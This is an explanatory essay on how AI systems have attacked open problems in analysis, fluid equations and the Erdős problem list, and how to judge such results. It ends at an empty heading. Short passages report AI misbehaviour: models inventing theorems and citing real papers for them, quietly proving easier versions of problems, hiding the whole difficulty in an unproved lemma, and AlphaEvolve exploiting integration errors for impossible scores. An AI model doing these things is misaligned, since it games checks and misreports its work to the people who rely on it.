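# AI and open problems in analysis and partial differential equations: what counts as progress

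## Background: why a mathematical question stays open and how AI systems attack it

Analysis is the branch of mathematics built on limits. It includes calculus, the theory of inequalities and the study of spaces whose points are functions. A partial differential equation (PDE) relates a function of several variables to its rates of change. The standard equations for heat, waves and fluid flow are PDEs. An open problem is a precisely stated question with no known answer in the literature.

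Since late 2025, AI systems have solved many open problems. Specialists had failed to solve some of them for generations, while others had received very little attention. All of them are called open in the literature, so a report that an AI system has solved "an open problem" means little unless the reader knows why the problem was open.

### The heat equation as an example

Take a thin metal ring of circumference 2π. Let u(x, t) be the temperature at position x and time t, measured from the ring's average temperature, so that u averages zero around the ring. The heat equation is

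∂u/∂t = μ ∂²u/∂x²

where the constant μ is larger for materials through which heat spreads quickly. At a hot spot the temperature curve bends downward, the right-hand side is negative, and the metal cools. At a cold spot the reverse happens.

An analyst might ask how quickly the ring evens out. One way to make the question precise is to track E(t) = ∫u² dx, the squared temperature added up around the ring, which is zero only when the temperature is uniform. Differentiating E, substituting the heat equation and integrating by parts gives

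dE/dt = −2μ ∫(∂u/∂x)² dx.

The right-hand side is never positive, so E cannot grow. The Poincaré inequality, a standard result, gives ∫u² dx ≤ ∫(∂u/∂x)² dx for any function on this ring that averages zero. Hence dE/dt ≤ −2μE, so E(t) ≤ E(0)e^(−2μt) and the unevenness decays exponentially. An and Xu (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Advection-Diffusion Equations*, start from the same two facts and then add a flow that stirs the fluid. Stirring can speed up the decay, and specialists have studied for years by how much.

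This argument is a proof because each step follows from definitions or earlier results, and the conclusion covers every possible starting temperature. If somebody conjectured that E always falls at least as fast as e^(−4μt), a single counterexample would refute the conjecture. The function u = e^(−μt) sin x is one, since it solves the heat equation and its E falls exactly as e^(−2μt). An improved bound is a more modest result. If the literature contained only the estimate E(t) ≤ E(0)e^(−μt), the calculation with the Poincaré inequality would double the guaranteed rate. The sine solution shows that nobody can improve the rate further, and analysts call such a bound sharp. A proof or a counterexample resolves a question, but an improved bound leaves it open unless the bound is sharp.

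For some equations, it is unclear whether a smooth solution lasts. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and for roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down after a finite time, with some quantity growing without limit. Analysts call this breakdown a blowup, or singularity. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, found by one of the company's internal AI systems, that a blowup can happen.

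### Where open problems come from

The best-known open problems are named conjectures. Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, which has consequences for the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859. Mathematicians tried and failed to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The Clay Mathematics Institute included it, along with the Navier–Stokes question, among its seven Millennium Prize Problems, with a reward of $1 million. The official wording of a prize problem can matter a great deal. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof seems to qualify for the money only through a controversial loophole.

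Other questions are recorded in lists. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters, often offering cash rewards of $10 to several thousand dollars. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began to collect them on a website, which by the summer of 2026 held 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Erdős sometimes wrote ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each question.

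Many open questions have no name or prize, appear on no list, and are stated only in a sentence or two of a research paper. *Long-time behavior of optimal mixing in an advection-diffusion shell model* (2026), a paper on how well a flow can mix a fluid, mentions in passing that the optimality of some earlier examples remains unresolved. Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, took up questions about Banach spaces, which are spaces (often of functions) with a notion of length. One question appears in a doctoral thesis and another in a post on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. They point out that such a question may have a proof, a counterexample or an answer already implicit in known results. It may also remain open because of a real obstruction.

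### Why a problem is still open

A question keeps the label "open" until somebody changes it. In Bloom's database, the label means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none, according to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025 their team, led from Google DeepMind, ran a research agent built on the Gemini model on the 700 problems then labelled open. Human graders found 63 of the answers technically correct, but 50 of these addressed a defective or misread version of the question. Of the 13 that addressed what Erdős meant to ask, 8 were to problems already solved in the literature and 5 seemed to be new. The team concluded that these problems had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were difficult.

 

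A problem can be open because it is hard, because experts neglected it, because its wording is faulty, or because nobody noticed that an existing paper answers it. The significance of a correct proof depends on which of these reasons applies.

Mathematicians working on a hard problem accumulate failed attempts and partial results. One example is Erdős's 1946 unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model refuted his conjecture using algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Quanta Magazine reported that within days mathematicians had used related techniques to solve other important problems. A result like this is strong evidence of the AI system's ability, because capable people had looked for an answer and missed it. It also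 gives mathematicians the answer and possibly a method.

It is harder to tell from outside when a problem is open because of neglect. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) keeps a public record of AI work on the Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's summary of his caveats, the problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and many of the easier ones never had serious study. A problem can therefore stay on a list for fifty years with little work done on it. Feng and colleagues write that the right expert could easily have solved any of the open questions they answered, but that experts have limited time. When an AI system solves a problem that experts could probably have solved but had put off, the result shows that the system can do competent specialist work without waiting for a specialist. That ability may be very useful in bulk, but each result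 usually adds only a small fact to mathematics and is weak evidence that the system can do what specialists cannot.

Some problems stay open partly because they are hard and partly because few people work on them. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov proposed a fast method for finding the minimum of a function, and for 42 years nobody could prove that it always settles on the right value. Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, had tried and failed a few times. In October 2025 Ryu tried again with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and had a proof within days. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* quotes Ryu as saying that he knows ten people who would very much appreciate a solution. Because so few people were interested, the 42 years probably make the problem look harder than it was, though Ryu's earlier attempts show that it wasn't entirely neglected.

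An AI system can also succeed by solving a problem that was worded incorrectly. Bloom's site had copied Erdős problem 75 accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős had misstated it there. The Gemini agent correctly solved the problem as written, which was not trivial. Such an answer is evidence of sound reasoning, but it does not resolve the intended question and mainly gives mathematicians a reason to correct the statement.

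When the answer to an open problem already exists in the literature, the significance of an AI system's answer depends largely on how the system found it. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Erdős problem 1089, though the paper's authors seem not to have known that they had resolved anything. A system that finds such a remark has done a good literature search, and people working on the problem can stop. A system that writes out a proof may have derived it, or may have reproduced it from its training text without attribution, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". Their count of new solutions fell from nine to five after they finished searching the literature and consulting outside experts, so a claim of novelty made on the day of an announcement is best treated as provisional.

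### How an AI system produces a proof

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to produce more text in reply to a prompt. In the simplest case, someone types in the problem and the model writes an argument. That argument is often wrong, so people usually run the model in a loop of attempts and checks. Ryu ran the loop by hand, checking each of ChatGPT's attempts, keeping the correct steps and feeding them back with a new prompt. Liam Price, an amateur who works on Erdős problems, gives each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check and repeats this until a solution seems correct.

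An agent is a language model that runs inside a program which lets it act repeatedly and use tools such as web search. Several agents can divide the work. An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, describe an open-source system of this type, whose mode for harder problems runs as follows:

- One agent surveys the literature.
- A second breaks the problem into intermediate claims and records which claims depend on which.
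- A prover writes a complete proof along those lines.
- Verifiers check the proof, first for its overall structure and citations and then step by step.
- If the proof fails, a regulator decides whether to repair it under the same plan, revise the plan, or start again with a new one.

The division of labour addresses faults the team had observed. A model that checks a proof in the session where it wrote the proof tends to approve its own mistakes, so QED's verifiers receive only the problem and the finished text. Models also invented theorems and attributed them to real papers, and wrote "clearly" where a step needed an argument. Some changed the problem, for example by strengthening an assumption, and then proved the easier version, so QED compares the problem statement word by word with the original.

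Seven experts supplied 18 research projects, and QED solved 5 of them without further help. The failures matter as much as the successes because they let readers calculate a success rate, which many announcements don't give.

The scale of the search varies widely. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the solutions for a set of ten results in August 2026 at roughly $2,000, at the company's customer prices. A month later, the Navier–Stokes proof took 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026).

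### Three ways to check a proof

Traditionally, an expert checks a proof by reading it. Acuaviva and Acuaviva checked their model's proofs this way. They followed the argument, confirmed that each cited theorem applied, and compared the result with the original question. An expert can also judge whether the result is interesting. But few people can read a specialised proof reliably, and a model can write proofs much faster than they can read them.

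A second model can do some of the grading, but the evidence on how far to trust it is mixed. QED's verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17 verdicts. In the Gemini project, human graders could settle whether 200 of the answers passed by the verifier were correct, and they found 137 of them fundamentally flawed. Newer models and stricter checking may explain part of the difference. But 17 is also a small sample. Even if the verdicts were independent, 17 in a row without error would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true error rate of about one in six.

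The strictest check of the reasoning uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker. To put the heat-equation argument into Lean, a person or a model would write the equation, the assumption that u averages zero and the claimed inequality, then supply every step, including the conditions for differentiating under the integral sign, which a written proof often skips. Commands called tactics break the goal into simpler ones until none remain. A small program, the kernel, then checks the completed proof against the rules of logic. A model can read Lean's error messages and try again. A Lean certificate is a complete proof, accepted by Lean, of a formal statement. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that acceptance does not establish that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

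In January 2026 Feng and colleagues noted that mathematicians had translated only a tiny part of the research literature into Lean, so a system confined to Lean could not draw on most known theorems. One way round this is to find the argument in ordinary mathematical language and translate it afterwards, as OpenAI did for its ten August results. Translation has also become much faster. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that Claude took 11 days to produce a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify.

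### From the Olympiad to autumn 2026

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That October, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten Erdős problems still marked open. In January 2026 two young enthusiasts used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728, which had no known solution. In February AI systems solved more than half of the ten research questions in the First Proof challenge. The unit distance counterexample followed in May, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks posed more than fifty years earlier (*ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, Scientific American). OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof on September 8. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude,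 released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm the next day that every step was valid.

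## AlphaEvolve's 67 problems and the search for candidate singularities

A year before AI systems wrote complete proofs for the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results of autumn 2026, much of the AI work in analysis produced mathematical objects. Some were functions that tightened a known inequality, and others were very accurate numerical descriptions of how a fluid equation might break down. Mathematicians then had to work out what each object proved. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and Bogdan Georgiev of Google DeepMind worked on searches for both kinds.

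### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 as an agent for designing algorithms. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any proposed program and gives it a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some of the best-scoring programs so far.
2. A Gemini model rewrites parts of them, taking account of the description and any advice from the user.
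3. The evaluator runs each new program for a fixed time and scores the mathematical object it produces.
4. The programs with high scores join the pool for the next round.

Many of the model's suggestions can be bad without harming the result, because the evaluator discards them.

Suppose the aim is to join 50 points with as many links as possible while avoiding triangles and loops of four links. A conventional search adds or removes one link at a time, whereas AlphaEvolve changes the program that generates the network. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that this helps because short programs can generate many of the best objects, but often can't generate the many irregular near-misses.

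AlphaEvolve ran in "search mode" on most of the problems. In this mode, each program is itself a search method, with perhaps 100 seconds to improve on the best object found so far, so one slow call to the language model can start a fast search through millions of candidates. In "generalizer mode", the program must produce an object of any size n, and the evaluator tests it on many sizes. This is harder, but it can reveal a pattern that somebody can then prove for every n.

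### An inequality as an example

Take a function f that is never negative and is zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. Its autoconvolution,

(f∗f)(t) = ∫ f(x) f(t − x) dx,

measures how much f overlaps with a reflected copy of itself shifted by t. One of the 67 problems asks for the largest constant C such that

max over t of (f∗f)(t) ≥ C (∫ f dx)²

for every such f. The constant matters in the study of Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum.

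Since the inequality must hold for every f, any single f gives an upper bound on C. If f equals 1 on the whole interval, its integral is 1/2 and its autoconvolution is greatest at t = 0, where it is also 1/2. The ratio is (1/2)/(1/4) = 2, so C ≤ 2. The function f(x) = 1/√(2x + 1/2) gives a lower bound than this. Its integral is 1, and its autoconvolution equals π/2 for every t between −1/2 and 0, then falls, so C ≤ π/2, or about 1.5708. This function does better because its autoconvolution is spread evenly across many shifts instead of peaking at one.

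A step function with only ten steps disproves an earlier conjecture that the answer was π/2. Before the AlphaEvolve study, a numerical search had lowered the upper bound to 1.50992. The team described the method behind that search to AlphaEvolve, which found step functions that lowered the bound to 1.5032. Although this bound came from a numerical search, it is a theorem, because when the steps have equal width, the graph of f∗f consists of straight segments, so its maximum lies at one of finitely many corners and the ratio can be calculated exactly.

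The value of C is still unknown. A single function is enough to give an upper bound, but a lower bound requires a proof that covers every possible f. The best lower bound in the paper is 1.28, so AlphaEvolve narrowed the range for C from 1.28–1.50992 to 1.28–1.5032, which removes about 3% of the gap. Even if its next function were the best possible, the calculation would not prove that no better one exists.

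### How the 67 problems turned out

Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner, both of Google DeepMind, chose the problems with Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao. The problems came from the literature in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and some had already been solved. Most concerned bounds on a number, because AlphaEvolve needs candidate answers it can score. The team set out to report every problem it tried, including those it attempted only briefly.

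By Quanta Magazine's count, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short on 8. This success rate is for problems chosen to suit the tool. Matching the known result is the best possible outcome if that result is already optimal, but it adds nothing new on an open problem.

The improvements vary a great deal in size:

- For Erdős's minimum overlap problem, AlphaEvolve lowered an upper bound by about three millionths, from 0.3809268 to 0.380924.
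- In 11 dimensions, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, where the previous record was 592. The best upper bound is 868.
- For another autoconvolution constant, which cannot exceed 1, it raised the lower bound from 0.88922 to 0.961 using a function with 50,000 steps.

AlphaEvolve's experiment with Kakeya sets led to a complete formal proof in three dimensions. A Kakeya set in a finite field is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and the problem is to find how small such a set can be. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction that works for infinitely many primes. Deep Think, a Gemini-based reasoning system, proved a formula for the size of the set, and AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, formalized that proof in Lean. The result slightly refines the previous bound. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was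 too difficult for AlphaProof, so the team checked it by hand.

### Was it months of expert work?

Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results with a few months of work. The team members, who were not experts in many of the fields, got comparable results "in the span of a day or two". This is an early, clear statement of the argument about deferred effort, the work that experts had put off. Georgiev and colleagues found more generally that AlphaEvolve excels at constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

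The "a few months" figure is an informed guess, because nobody timed an expert on the same problems. The "day or two" is easier to check against the project's dates. The project began in January 2025 and had covered 67 problems by late May, roughly 100 working days later. Even if all four mathematicians had done nothing else, they would have spent about six person-days on each problem, much less than a few months. This estimate excludes the work of building AlphaEvolve.

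In a blog post quoted in the Physics Forums thread *AlphaEvolve*, Tao compared many of the results to what an expert user of traditional optimisation software might achieve. Several of the results fit that comparison. The four-dimensional Kakeya construction was close to one in the literature, and the team thought that ordinary trial and error could have found it, though slowly. But after AlphaEvolve reached 1.5032 in the worked example, Damek Davis tried a range of other optimisation methods and could not improve on it, which suggests that the result was not easy to find. Conventional methods were competitive on the constant that rose to 0.961. AlphaEvolve's first quick run reached 0.8962, and Boyer and Li independently reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods. The team ran AlphaEvolve for longer after seeing their result.

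The claim that the team managed without expertise is weaker. On a problem about sets of whole numbers whose differences cover a long range, AlphaEvolve could not beat the known bound of 2.6571 on its own. It reached 2.6390 after the team gave it code for a classical construction. Georgiev and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when the user was an expert in the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent many months learning which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions.

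Scoring rules are difficult to design because the search optimises whatever the evaluator measures. On the first problem the team attempted, also about autoconvolutions, AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It repeatedly produced highly irregular functions that exploited errors in the numerical integration to get impossibly high scores. Step functions with fixed widths avoid this, and the team used them on its later autoconvolution problems.

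So Gómez-Serrano's remark seems about right where the useful methods are already known and the remaining work is a long numerical search. It is less informative about problems where choosing the method is the hard part. Georgiev and colleagues suggest using the tool to distinguish these two kinds of problem, labeling inequalities "AlphaEvolve-hard" if it fails to make progress on them. If AlphaEvolve quickly improved a bound, that would be fair evidence that people had neglected it. A failure would be harder to interpret, since AlphaEvolve also performs poorly when the score doesn't reflect partial progress.

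Other people soon built on the work. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Tao wrote two papers that started from AlphaEvolve constructions, and in one of them a simpler, human-designed construction replaced the original. In January 2026 five mathematicians reported that an AlphaEvolve program had led them to large hypercubes in the structure of permutations, although they had used AlphaEvolve to search for something else. By May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) had published a statement in which Tao described using such tools to look for counterexamples to an inequality, or to check a guess about the best function, before trying to prove anything.

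### Self-similar solutions

A function can improve a bound without being the best possible, but the search for singularities in fluids involves solving equations, and a function that nearly solves an equation is not yet a solution.

Burgers' equation,

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = 0,

is a simple one-dimensional model of a fluid without viscosity. Fast fluid catches up with slower fluid ahead of it, and the graph of the velocity u steepens until it becomes vertical. A self-similar solution keeps the same shape throughout, while its height and width change as fixed powers of the time remaining. If the singularity occurs at t = 1, such a solution has the form

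u(x, t) = (1 − t)^λ U(y), with y = x/(1 − t)^(1+λ).

The function U is called the profile. Substituting this form into Burgers' equation and cancelling a power of 1 − t leaves an equation that does not contain time:

−λU + ((1 + λ)y + U) dU/dy = 0.

For λ = 1/2, one solution is the curve y = −U − U³. Its slope at the centre is −1, so the slope of u at x = 0 is −1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Apart from a straight line, the equation has profiles that are smooth everywhere only when λ is 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on. A search therefore has to find the right λ as well as the profile.

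Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, looked for profiles that are especially hard to find. A stable singularity still forms if the initial state changes slightly. An unstable one needs perfectly tuned initial conditions, so a simulation that moves forward in time drifts away from it as small errors grow. The profile equation avoids that drift because it contains no time. The team cared about unstable singularities because specialists suspected that any singularity of the Euler or Navier–Stokes equations in a fluid without boundaries would be unstable. (The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity.)

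### What the neural networks found

The team used physics-informed neural networks, small networks that take a position y and return the value of the profile there. They are unrelated to chatbots. Training adjusts each network to reduce the residual, the amount by which the candidate profile fails to satisfy the equation. An exact solution has zero residual everywhere.

Wang and colleagues built known properties of the profile, such as its symmetry and its behaviour far away, into the networks. Their optimisation method was practical only because the networks were small, with at most tens of thousands of adjustable numbers. Reaching a residual of about 10⁻⁸ could take as little as three hours on one graphics chip. For some profiles, they then trained a second network to correct the error left by the first. They searched three systems of equations.

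| Equations | Profiles | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos (CCF), a one-dimensional model | Stable, first unstable and second unstable | About 10⁻¹³ for the stable and first unstable profiles, 10⁻⁷ for the second unstable |
| Incompressible porous media (IPM), with a boundary | Stable and three unstable | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Boussinesq, a model of atmospheric flow, with a boundary | Stable and three unstable | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

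Researchers already knew the stable Boussinesq profile and the first two CCF profiles, but not to this accuracy. An earlier neural-network calculation for Boussinesq had errors of about 10⁻³. The best CCF residuals are close to the precision limit of the computer's standard arithmetic. The Boussinesq results also bear on the Euler equations, because the two behave almost identically near a boundary when the flow is symmetric about an axis.

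### From an accurate candidate to a theorem

A tiny residual does not guarantee that an exact solution exists. For the equation x² + 10⁻¹⁴ = 0, x = 0 gives a residual of only 10⁻¹⁴, yet no real number solves the equation. For x² − 2 = 0, the candidate x = 1.414 gives a much larger residual, about 0.0006, but the graph of x² − 2 has a slope of about 2.8 there, so moving x by roughly 0.0002 removes the error. The graph of x² + 10⁻¹⁴ has slope zero at x = 0, and moving x in either direction increases the residual.

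A computer-assisted proof makes the same kind of argument for a whole function. It usually has three parts:

- The proof bounds the residual everywhere, including between the points where the computer sampled it. Interval arithmetic does this by replacing each number with a range certain to contain the true value, which takes account of rounding errors.
- It shows, with explicit constants, how strongly the equation responds to small changes in the profile. This plays the part of the slope.
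- It shows that the remaining nonlinear effects are too small to spoil the correction.

If the bounds satisfy its conditions, a fixed-point theorem can guarantee an exact profile near the numerical one. *Asymptotically Self-Similar Blowup for 3D Incompressible Euler* (2026) uses this method for flows whose initial velocity is not perfectly smooth. Another method is to prove that a true solution starting near the approximate profile stays near it, in rescaled coordinates, until the singularity forms. The largest residual a proof can tolerate depends on the equation. Wang and colleagues judged 10⁻¹³ sufficient for CCF, and in September 2025 they said a rigorous proof was in preparation.

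Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou had already used such estimates to prove blowup for the Boussinesq and Euler equations with a boundary. *Singularity Formation* (2026) explains that their numerical profile came from a simulation in rescaled coordinates, without a neural network. Much of the difficulty in these problems lies in the estimates. *Analytic finite-rank corrections for singularly weighted estimates in a computer-assisted proof* (2026), which builds on their work, stresses that finding an approximate profile is not the main challenge.

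Computer-assisted proofs may also be hard to learn from. One already existed for a one-dimensional model of the boundary singularity, but most readers would struggle to digest or reproduce it. *Asymptotically self-similar finite-time blowups of the generalized Constantin–Lax–Majda model* (2026) proves the same theorem without computer assistance, which makes it easier to see why the theorem is true.

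### What later work did with the candidates

This kind of accuracy turned out not to require neural networks. Yang, Amoudruz and Koumoutsakos (2026), in *Discovery of Singularities in Partial Differential Equations Using Adaptive Numerical Discretizations*, represented profiles with overlapping polynomials. They reached residuals between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹⁰ for a family of one-dimensional models, and about 10⁻⁸ in part of the domain for the Boussinesq equations. They had the advantage of working after others had shown that such profiles could be found.

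In *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³*, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (September 2026) used a neural network to find a candidate singularity for the Euler equations in unbounded space, which Wang and colleagues had named as a key remaining challenge. Interval arithmetic certified a residual of order 10⁻³ at the worst point. A companion paper, *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (Duruisseaux, Ganeshram and colleagues, 2026), reduces the rest of the proof to a long but finite list of estimates. The singularity remains a candidate unless a computer can certify all of them with enough margin.

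The 2026 proofs of blowup for the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations were found without that list. Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on the 2025 search, proved blowup for Euler in a periodic box with Alpöge and Coiculescu in November 2026. Their paper, *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*, adds ever finer waves near a single point and does not start from a self-similar profile. The theorem leaves open whether the singularity that Ganeshram and colleagues computed exists.

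## The Erdős problems: telling neglected questions from hard ones

Most Erdős problems belong to number theory or to combinatorics, the study of discrete structures such as networks and sets of whole numbers. Only a few belong to analysis, including the Erdős similarity problem. It asks whether, for every infinite set of real numbers, some set of positive total length contains no shifted and rescaled copy of that infinite set.

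The list still matters for analysis and PDEs because, among large collections of open problems, it has the best records of neglect, failed attempts and forgotten solutions. An analyst who reads that an AI system has answered a question from an old paper usually has no way to look up how many people had tried to answer it. For an Erdős problem, much of that history is on the problem's web page.

### How Bloom built the list

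Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which Erdős problems had solutions and which people had forgotten. In early 2023 he gathered a couple of hundred for his own use and put them on a website so he could reach them from anywhere. Quanta Magazine reports that he hoped modern methods would clear up many of the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems", so he expected from the start that the list would mix neglected questions with hard ones.

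Between January 2024 and August 2025, before most of the AI work, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved". Some of these changes only recorded that somebody had rediscovered or verified an older proof. In August 2025 Bloom added a comment thread to each problem, where professionals and amateurs began to post examples, partial arguments and corrections.

That autumn Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used GPT-5 to search the literature. Their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists published solutions to 10 problems and notable partial progress on 10 more. At the end of October the site still listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. Sawhney and Sellke note that mathematicians had spent a fair amount of effort on Erdős problems that somebody had already solved.

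Enthusiasts ran into the same difficulty. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted an AI proof for problem 333, believing it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own before any human. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. The label "open" was provisional and could be wrong even when Erdős had published the answer himself.

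Terence Tao has warned against comparing raw counts of solved problems, partly because the problems differ so much in difficulty. He gave another reason in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote this remark in *FrontierMath Erdős* and add that the number of announced solutions is reported without the number of attempts. Tao also pointed out that companies often leave out the computing cost and the amount of human guidance, and that it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

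### Searches through hundreds of problems

Three studies do report how many problems their systems tried. In the earliest, the Gemini project of December 2025, Feng and colleagues used the agent's own verifier to screen its answers to the 700 problems, and 212 passed as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most working outside their own specialities, narrowed these to 27 that deserved close study. Specialists then examined the 27 and kept the 5 apparently new solutions and the 8 older ones.

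Of the five new solutions, only those to problems 652 and 1051 answered the whole problem, and the solution to 652 follows immediately from published results. The other three each answered one part of a multi-part problem. The project's experts judged that none of the five would make a research paper by itself and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. They thought most highly of the solution to problem 1051, which they tentatively called "slightly non-trivial". Mathematicians working with the AI later generalised it in a research paper.

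For five of the eight older solutions, the agent found the published answer. For the other three, it wrote a proof, and people later found an earlier one. One of these three, problem 397, is a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, so an "open" problem could be within reach of a very good school student.

Later accounts give even fewer new solutions. Quanta Magazine counts four of the thirteen as new and nine as old, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also gives four. Feng and colleagues had warned that their count was at best an upper bound. Mathematicians rarely publish a result that somebody else has already proved, and the team suggests that this happened so often here because the earlier solutions were too simple to attract attention. They think it highly plausible that people had also found the remaining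 solutions but never considered them important enough to publish.

A second team at Google DeepMind avoided the problem of grading by requiring formal proofs. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on all 353 statements of open Erdős problems that volunteers and colleagues had written in Lean. The agent drafts a proof and uses Lean's error messages to revise it. It can also send smaller steps to AlphaProof, and its parallel searches share a ranked pool of partial proofs. The team stopped a search if it had not found a proof after 3,000 rounds.

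The agent proved 9 of the 353 statements. Adamczewski and Bloom later worked out what those nine results settled on Bloom's list:

- Problems 26, 125, 152 and 846 were clearly resolved.
- Problem 741 now counts as solved, although one reading of it remains open.
- Problem 12 has three parts, and the agent settled two of them.
- For problem 138 the agent proved only a variant, so the main problem remains open.

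The answer to problem 741 depends on what "density" means. The density of a set of whole numbers is roughly the fraction of all whole numbers it contains. If that fraction keeps rising and falling as one counts higher, mathematicians use an upper density and a lower density instead. The agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density. Nobody had settled it for lower density.

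Mathematicians had already worked on some of these problems. Erdős and Sárközy posed problem 12 in 1970, and at least three papers on it appeared between 2001 and 2016. So the nine results were probably less obscure on average than those of the Gemini project. The agent still failed on more than 97% of the statements. In a sample of failures that the team examined, the agent often left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the problem. In others it relied on "established" theorems that did not exist.

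### Choosing the problems in advance

Bloom had long objected to using his list to test AI, because many of the solved problems were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. In the summer of 2026, he and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, designed a test to meet this objection. Bloom selected 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open. He chose only those whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field.

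The selection is one mathematician's judgement, as Bloom admits. But Bloom made it before the models ran, so it could not depend on which problems they solved.

Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It worked without internet access or human help, but had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A separate checker then confirmed that the proof was valid and that the model had not altered the statement.

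GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none of the 68. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, proving problem 126 for $247 and disproving problem 74 for $218. Problem 126 is about how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers. Problem 74 is about how many colours a network may need when linked points must have different colours and every finite piece of the network is nearly two-colourable.

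Epoch AI then made more attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all attempts GPT-6 Astra solved five of the conjectures:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
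| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The three additional solutions all cost more than $300. Chance also played a part. The model solved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each, so a single attempt can miss a problem the model can solve. But repeated attempts did not help with most of the list. All 172 of the team's attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures failed.

Progress on the 68 problems has since been fast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of them as solved by October 29, many in the large set of proofs that OpenAI released that month. Bloom had estimated that AI systems had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August. The 17 include solutions by anyone, at any cost and after any number of attempts, so they are not a benchmark score.

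### Success rates and the cost of a solution

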